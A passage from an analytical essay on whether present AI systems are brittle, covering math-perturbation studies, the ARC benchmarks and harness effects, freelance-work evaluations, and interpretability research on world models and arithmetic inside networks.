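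The circularity is a problem for tests of conversation. In a 2025 San Diego experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but a system trained on human writing might well achieve that by imitation. The circularity matters less when something other than a human reader checks the answer. Salvaggio concedes this for programming, where a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same reasoning applies to computer-checked proofs. His objection is therefore strongest for tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where it matters who is speaking as well as what they say.

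"Functionalism" is also a slightly misleading label. Philosophers usually use it for the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, including its effects on other internal states. Such a functionalist can deny that Block's lookup table thinks, because nothing inside it plays the role of a belief. The four scholars treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, as we do with other people, so they don't need to define intelligence as behaviour. Salvaggio also relies on behaviour when he says that current systems don't act as if they know the law, because they don't value truth.

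*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, makes a simpler objection that is harder to answer. Human-level intelligence is a set of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. People usually have these abilities together, so we rarely have to say which ones the word requires. LLMs have some without the others. A model can solve doctoral-level problems yet be unable to learn a colleague's preferences over six months, except from notes. So even if the four scholars are right that present methods have produced general intelligence, it doesn't follow that those methods will produce the rest of what people can do.

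## How brittle present systems are

We should measure three aspects of brittleness separately, because a program can lose marks on a single test for many reasons: how much accuracy it loses when irrelevant details of a task change, how well it does on tasks unlike those it trained on, and how often it finishes a long piece of work without a mistake that ruins it. A program can do well on one of these measures and very badly on another. MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections, would have given the same advice whatever the patient's name was, but it was useless for other illnesses.

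### Irrelevant details

The kiwi problem that Mitchell describes comes from GSM-Symbolic, a test that Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They started from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, because they suspected that models had trained on its questions. In one problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys some bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so she bought 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 such problems into templates, used a program to generate 50 versions of each with different names and numbers, and tested more than twenty models on them.

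Changing the names in the problems had little effect on scores, though changing the numbers had more. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 87% on the original problems and averaged 79% on the new versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Adding a sentence that looked relevant but wasn't, like the one about the small kiwis, had a much larger effect. GPT-4o fell to 63% and OpenAI's o1-preview to 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

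The evidence from changed numbers is weak. Desi Ivanova and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that chance alone produces large differences between sets of 100 questions. For a model that is right 79% of the time, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 0.79 × 0.21 / 100, or about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 sets could easily be 18 points apart, and the gap for Gemma was only about 12. Its fall from 87% to 79% is about two standard deviations, which is suggestive at most. Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, which makes the arithmetic harder, so the change wasn't irrelevant.

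The results with added sentences are much stronger evidence, because chance cannot explain a fall of 32 points. But Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the problems to people, and people have a similar weakness. In a French experiment around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an age from the numbers. They had learned to use every number in a school problem, and a model trained on thousands of school problems may have picked up the same habit.

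Later studies found smaller effects in models trained to reason. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. This roughly tripled the error rates of two reasoning models, from a base of only a few per cent. In the same year Kaixuan Huang and colleagues found a more worrying fault, which is that some models overlook changes that matter. They altered hard problems slightly so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower, and some models kept using the old method without checking whether it still applied.

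These studies are too old to settle how the models of late 2026 behave. The best recent evidence is indirect and comes from the ARC puzzles, where several models now get nearly every item right on a hidden test. Each item looks different from the last, so these models can't be losing much accuracy to differences in appearance within that format.

### Long chains of steps

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested what happens when a problem gets longer but its rules stay the same. Their best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back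 on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on this and three other puzzles. The ordinary models did as well or better on the shortest problems, and the reasoning models did better on medium-length ones. Beyond a certain length, all of them failed completely. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less reasoning, although they were well short of their output limit. Including the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples of the river crossing were rarer on the web.

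Alex Lawsen, a researcher, wrote a widely circulated reply with Claude's help. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing problems had no solution, because a boat for three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. The Apple researchers had therefore marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable problems. The reply also said that the models ran out of room to write down long solutions, and that they did much better when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but its point about the river crossing is correct. Its point about room is less convincing, because an eight-disc puzzle takes only 255 moves, which would easily have fitted.

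Occasional errors explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error in 36% of attempts, and with 99% accuracy per move it almost never will. Most people would also make a mistake if they had to write down a thousand moves without touching the discs.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this explanation in November 2025 by solving the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning training. In each call, they gave the model the strategy and the current position and asked for one move. They repeated the call until one answer was several votes ahead of any other. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, the calls are independent, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins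 about once in 96 million moves (99^4 to 1), so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 1%.

Fixing the failure on long Hanoi problems didn't require a new kind of model. But Meyerson and colleagues had to supply the strategy and the division into steps, which they could do because people had understood the puzzle since the nineteenth century. In most long jobs, the steps aren't already known and somebody has to work them out.

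### The ARC puzzles from 2019 to 2025

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test performance on unfamiliar tasks for which nobody has supplied the steps. In one puzzle from the 2019 set, ARC-AGI-1, the starting grids show green lines on a black background. In the finished grids, any black cells enclosed by the green lines have turned yellow.

For years language models could solve almost none of the ARC puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles in that year's contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, against a target of 85%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had included the public training puzzles in o3's training, as the rules allowed. ARC Prize's *Results*,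 a table of scores from June to November 2026, has ten entries from three companies at exactly 98.5%. Perhaps all ten fail the same few puzzles, in which case those puzzles may be flawed.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that need several rules at once. In one of them, a few small shapes at the top of the grid serve as a key, each with a different colour and number of holes. The larger shapes below are all one colour, and the solver must recolour each of them to match the key shape with the same number of holes. The hard part is seeing that the shapes at the top are instructions for the rest of the grid.

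Models that had made progress on the first set failed almost completely on the second. eWeek reported that, at the launch, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3%, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3%. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), compares o3's 3% with 60% for the average human. This was good evidence of brittleness, because the models did so badly even though the grids and colours were the same as before and people could still solve many of the tasks.

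Programs with no neural network can also do much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes a solver that evolves explicit symbolic programs. It solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, or 27.5%, but only 2.5% of a hidden set from ARC-AGI-2. The paper attributes this to the solver's limited stock of operations and ways of combining them. A sharp drop between the two versions therefore doesn't show that neural networks in particular are at fault.

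Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose faster than they had on its predecessor. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the winning score was 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year. In such a loop, a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, checks it against the examples, and revises it until it fits. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq used a refinement loop with GPT-5.2 and scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%.

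The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) makes the obvious objection in its title, that people can prepare for a test once its format is public. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. In Chollet's terms, that training counts as experience and ought to lower the estimate of their systems' intelligence. The objection is strongly supported by a 2026 result that Faisal reports, in which a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small has not been trained on text about the world, so its score must come from specialising in this kind of puzzle.

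Specialisation can't fully explain the leading models' scores, since these models also write software and prove theorems with the same weights. Still, a high score on a format that has been public for a year is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than the low scores were at launch, so a fair test needs a format that is new to the models.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on 25 March 2026. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of turn-based games, handmade by human designers, that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. In the game code-named s5i5, coloured mechanisms grow, shrink or rotate when the player clicks on certain spots. The player has to find out which spots do what and which arrangement completes the level, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

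The score compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with a human baseline. The rules at launch squared this ratio, so a program that took ten times as many actions as the baseline would get 1% for the level rather than 10%. A low score could therefore mean either slow progress or none. A perfect score is also well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

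Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of play and reasoning, and reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 9 July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

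ARC Prize chooses formats that current models are bad at, so a very low opening score is almost guaranteed and isn't a new discovery about AI. The time models take to catch up is more informative. After each test was published, models took five years to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1, about nine months on ARC-AGI-2 (on its public puzzles), and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, and the scores can't rule this out, since 25 of the games have been public from the start. But Astra's scores come from unpublished games, and each game has its own rules.

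### Why the harness changes the score

With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the visible notes it selected. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, worked like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize ran Astra with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
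|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored about the same however much it reasoned before each move. When its earlier reasoning was not preserved, reasoning more helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to work the game out again every time. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

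The standard scores reflect some skill at note-taking as well as loss of memory. A player who woke up before every move with no memory of the game beyond a page of notes would struggle, but could learn to write better notes, which takes some skill in knowing what one will need later. Models have been improving at this. In the latest results with the standard harness, Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini scored 97.5% with a harness that preserved its reasoning, so the ranking of companies depends heavily on which harness is used.

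This makes some headlines about the test hard to interpret. OpenAI's published score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the public games. Even with the official harness, the model scored 13.3% on those games, compared with 7.8% on the hidden ones. The Decoder nevertheless presented the 38.3% as beating Opus 5's 30.2%. Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and they weren't developed for the test. He admitted that different settings for different companies make the comparison less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

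### What Astra's notation did

Astra wrote notes during the standard runs. In the game s5i5 it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning an ordered series of changes to the mechanisms with colour numbers 8 and 10. In another note it listed which spot on the screen rotates a mechanism and which ones lengthen or shorten it. In a different game, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

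The notation saved space and separated what Astra had established from what it still planned to do. A model can carry on from a list of controls and a plan, but if its notes record only that the player was making progress with the blue part, it has to explore more first. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models and says that Astra's stood out for precision and density. It did not test Astra with the notation forbidden, so we can't tell how many points the notation added.

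In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against the screen. MYCIN had no counterpart to this last program, which would reveal a mismatch if the game departed from Astra's account of the rules.

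Open models' failures suggest that the remaining difficulty lies mostly in working out what is happening in a game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent built on open models that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in 8.2 hours. It planned very efficiently once it understood a level, and most of its lost points came from misreading complicated changes on the screen. ARC Prize similarly reports that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

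Success in an unfamiliar game may not make the next one any easier for a model. *Continual-ARC* (2026) had the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro play a long series of games, using a harness that could store what the model learned along the way. The harness raised the share of levels solved from 25.8% to 65.8%. When the experimenters wiped the stored material after each game, the model still solved 65.8%, so the gain came from the better way of playing that the harness supplied. The memories reduced the model's spending by about 13% on games it had played before but did not reduce it on new ones, whereas a person who had played twenty such games would expect to be quicker at the next.

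### The results of December 2026 and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. The contest runs offline on limited hardware, so no entry can use a leading company's model. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25%. According to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

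ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. Such a test will be much harder to mark than a grid, which is either right or wrong, because somebody has to judge whether an idea is new, and a model trained on most of what people have written may draw on a precedent that the judge doesn't know. If models score close to zero when it opens, that will again be partly by design.

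### Whether the winning entries are hacks

The contest is a good test of the charge that AI programs are assemblies of engineering devices, because entrants publish how their systems work. Frieder built the ARC-AGI-2 entry described earlier, in which copies of an LLM write and test programs. Frieder's related system for the games scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder concludes that many complementary choices produced these scores and that there was "no silver bullet". This sounds like an admission, because a critic could say that if no principle explains the result, the system must be a pile of hacks.

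Most of the choices, though, were made to fit a large model into a small computer, not to solve puzzles, and someone with a bigger computer could leave them out. The model has 176 billion weights, and it had to run on a single graphics card for the games and on four modest ones for the grids. So Frieder removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining weights with only three bits each, and retrained the smaller network to imitate the original. Other changes moved part of the model's working memory off the graphics card and sped up its output.

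The remaining choices concern how the system plays. The agent tries a short series of actions to test a guess about the rules. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that persist when its working memory fills up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or add a learned strategy for exploring them. The procedure contains no information about any particular game and would also be a sensible way to investigate a broken washing machine, so it is much more general than MYCIN's rules about tetracycline.

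Frieder's result therefore supports the word "assembly" in step 1 of the argument, but gives little support to "brittle". A small change ruins a brittle machine, but if no component was decisive, removing one should lower the score somewhat and leave most of the ability intact. The critic's best reply is that the underlying LLM supplies most of the ability, and that we can't learn what is inside it by listing the parts around it. *Memento 3* (2026) makes a related point about another family of systems for these games, which build explicit models of each game's rules. Since strong LLMs can now complete nearly all the public games, completing them no longer shows that a particular design contributed anything. Showing that would require comparing two designs with the same LLM and the same budget, on games that neither had seen.

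### Freelance projects and office work

AI systems still fall far short in paid work, which often lacks the feedback that games and puzzles give when something has worked. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

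The best agent of 2025 passed 2.5% of the projects. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped far too early. A freelancer would have noticed these faults by opening the file before sending it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported pass rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

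That is a sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months, with no change of basic method, but the best model still falls short on most of the projects. Human freelancers would not score 100% either, because their work would be compared with work that a client had accepted, and a second freelancer would sometimes do worse. Without a score for ordinary freelancers, we can't say how far 41.3% is below theirs. But Astra plays unfamiliar games better than most people and fails about four out of five freelance projects, which is hard to square with the idea of a single level of ability.

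Epoch AI's trials use a stricter standard and a narrower range of work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own tasks to AI. Hong and colleagues recall that it failed all of them, although Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. They then built a larger collection of tasks from the organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which the model has to find the background information itself. By October the best models met about two thirds of the requirements. Hong later found six models below the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index of capabilities.

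Hong and colleagues give several reasons why high benchmark scores don't carry over to work like this. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and companies sometimes train for the test. The first reason probably matters most, because tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest to train on. If so, models should improve fastest where a computer can check the result and slowest where a person has to judge the quality of the whole. The known results fit this fairly well, though office tasks are also longer than games and need more background.

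Even the best models fail more often on longer tasks. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. If failures came at a steady rate, it would succeed about 80% of the time on five-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a quarter of an hour. Many employers would want a success rate closer to 99%, or at least a way to tell which results are wrong.

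These failures at work show that present systems are unreliable, but it is less clear that they are brittle. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on job after job looks more like a mediocre employee than like an expert system outside its speciality. To find out, researchers would have to test office work the way Mirzadeh and colleagues tested arithmetic. They could take a job that a model does well, change the client, the file format or one of the instructions, and see whether the quality falls slightly or collapses.

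## What trained networks contain: shortcuts or models of the world

Two programs can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so their failure rates aren't enough to distinguish them. Maudlin argued that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers. Interpretability researchers can partly work out how a trained network does this by recording every number it computes, changing some of them and seeing what happens to the answer.

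### How researchers read and edit a network

When an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To test whether these lists contain some fact, researchers train a probe, a very simple separate program that guesses the fact from the numbers. Suppose a network plays a board game and we want to know whether it represents whether a certain square is occupied. We record two of its numbers in four board positions. They are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) when the square is occupied, and (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.6) when it is empty. The first number minus the second is positive in the occupied cases and negative in the empty ones, so this subtraction works as a probe. Real probes use many more numbers, and researchers test them on positions they were not trained on.

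A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the numbers and let the computation continue. They can set units to zero, patch in numbers recorded from a different input, or push the numbers in the direction the probe found. In the board example, they would lower the first unit and raise the second until the probe read "empty". If the network then proposed a move onto that square, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the network uses this representation to choose its moves.

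### A board inside a game-playing network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tried this on a small eight-layer transformer. They trained it on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip lines of their opponent's discs. The training data listed the squares in the order of play but did not include the board or the rules. The trained network almost never chose an illegal move. In another run, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it. The network still played those games correctly, so it can't have been looking up stored games.

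Their best probes read the state of a square with under 2% error. The researchers then flipped a disc on the network's internal board without changing the list of moves it had received. On average, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

These edits are strong evidence that the network had a working model of the board. But in 2024 a group led by the forum user jylin04 studied how a network of this kind computes the board, and found many narrow rules, each about particular squares, where a person would apply one rule about flipping discs everywhere. So a network can be a bundle of heuristics and also contain a model of its world, because the heuristics can produce the model.

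### The map in the taxi network

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn a map of Manhattan from directions. They wrote taxi trips as text, giving a start, a destination and turns such as "north, north-east, east". They trained a transformer with 89 million weights on the shortest routes between intersections, and one with 1.5 billion on random walks through the streets. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

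Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test, which checked whether a network accepted the same legal continuations for any two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 for consistency on such pairs and the random-walk network scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it included flyovers that don't exist and streets pointing in impossible directions. They also forced detours by replacing some turns with random legal ones. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, only about two thirds of the shortest-path network's routes were valid, and at 10% hardly any were.

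Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. They also edited the position represented in the network, changing it to another intersection beside the taxi's destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the position was changed to a random intersection.

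The network got lost because it represents some 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the representations overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is about 48 degrees, so a signal for one is also about two thirds of a signal for the other (the cosine is 0.67). This usually does no harm, because neighbouring representations tend to belong to intersections with the same legal turns. But on long trips that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training, the correct signal weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

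The shortest-path network does lack the map. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of its intersections that reliably, although it found the best routes. The training data made most of the difference, rather than the network's smaller size. A network with 1.5 billion weights, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, reached only 17.1%, whereas one with about 88 million, trained on random walks, reached 99.7%. Shortest routes seem to expose a transformer to too little of the city.

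Changing the training target can help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method that also trains a network to predict its own next internal state, which is similar to LeCun's proposal. When Beckmann and colleagues added this target to a network trained on random walks, the share of street connections they could read rose from 81.9% to 94.8%. These changes to data and training are modest, and the network is still a transformer.

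### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network could have an accurate model of its world and be unable to apply it to anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this using planetary orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force.

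It did badly. When the researchers used a formula-finding program to describe its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

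Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the 2025 study turned positions into tokens. That study cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network therefore started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors.

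What the network then learned depended on how many earlier positions it could use. When it could use 100, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

The network with the longer history made better predictions without needing to use forces. It had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits, which is a real discovery about planets even though it doesn't explain why they move that way. Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they knew which law they wanted the network to learn. They also didn't repeat the test of learning a new task from a few examples. So their experiment shows that a transformer can represent forces, but not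 that it would discover them or be able to use them on other tasks.

Vafa and colleagues also found a pattern of errors that helps explain these results. When they trained Othello networks further to draw the board, the networks often drew boards that were wrong but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Training to predict the next token rewards a network for learning distinctions that affect that token, and the network may represent the rest less accurately. If so, networks should learn the most complete models of the world when many distinctions matter for predicting their training data, as they do when the data are random walks through a map.

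### Three ways of adding

Arithmetic is a good subject for this research because we know exactly what the general method is. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where the total starts again from 0 after 112. They had trained it on about 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got the rest right.

The network turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with trigonometry. An ordinary clock with 12 hours shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The standard formulas for adding angles give:

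- cosine of the total = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine of the total = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is 2 on a clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer scores 1, while 3 o'clock, 30 degrees off, scores 0.87. On a single clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers would score almost the same. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds, so answers close together on one clock are far apart on another.

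This is a general method for the problem, and nobody programmed trigonometry into the network. But the network could do nothing except add on this clock, and we can't assume a model trained on the internet adds in such a tidy way.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something much messier in four LLMs with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in activity recorded from a different one, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. If patching a component changed the answer, that component was involved in the arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, they found about 200 important units in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the units there. They matched 91% of these important units to a simple rule. For example, one unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes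 all the answers in that range more likely.

Rough rules like this can still combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose a second rule favours results ending in 8 and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three. In the real model, many units each add a little support. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the units for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less.

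"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concluded that the language models it studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers, and that better arithmetic might require fundamental changes to training and design. The evidence for the heuristics is good, at least for these models, which were answering immediately, without writing out any steps. One of them, Llama 3, also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to carry between. The suggestion about fundamental changes has held up less well, since companies have greatly improved arithmetic by having models write out their steps or run a program.

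Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024, mainly by using attribution graphs. *Understanding LLMs* explains that researchers make these graphs by replacing the parts of the model that are hard to interpret with substitutes made of simpler units, each of which responds to one recognisable thing, and tracing how these units influence each other. Because the substitutes are approximate, Anthropic checked the results by editing the original model.

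Haiku used two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to what it had done.

The same paper gives an example of two-step reasoning. Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", activating a representation of Texas along the way. When the researchers replaced this with a representation of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model evidently looked up the state and then its capital, though a more direct association between Dallas and Austin ran alongside these two steps. Willison (2025) highlights another finding, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages,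 which suggests that it doesn't learn everything separately for each language.

Research on newer models has not settled how they add. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model trained by reward to reason. Probes could read whether a column of a sum had a carry. But when Dalton patched in the opposite carry in 64 sums, the model never gave the complete answer that should have resulted. A more elaborate method succeeded in 12.5% of cases. The written working seemed to matter more, since blocking the model's access to steps about carries disturbed what followed more than blocking random steps did. A reasoning model may therefore follow the schoolbook method in its written steps without having it inside the network.

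Researchers may also have been looking for the wrong kind of carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity that they then round, rather than as a 0 or a 1. If so, an edit meant to switch it from 0 to 1 might not work. Dalton knows of no study that has established a conventional algorithm inside a reasoning model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes how LLMs do arithmetic as an open question.

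### The fractured-representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that the usual way of training networks may produce poor representations even when the output is perfect. Their evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred such networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and one of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used the usual method to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

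The two pictures look identical, but the networks are different inside. In the bred network, the units show orderly, symmetrical patterns, and changing a single weight might widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show an irregular patchwork, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the second representation fractured, because it handles one idea in several unconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes ideas that should be separate. They suspect LLMs have the same fault, and that it makes them worse at being creative and at learning new things.

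Their first LLM example comes from GPT-3, a 2020 model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers to get 9 things in all three tries, but added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese to get 10 animals in all three tries. If the model had a single method of adding, the type of object shouldn't matter. But six answers from an old model are weak evidence. The skull network was trained only to draw one picture, so it didn't need to learn general ideas, whereas an LLM has to predict a huge variety of text with a limited number of weights, which should favor reusing what it has learned.

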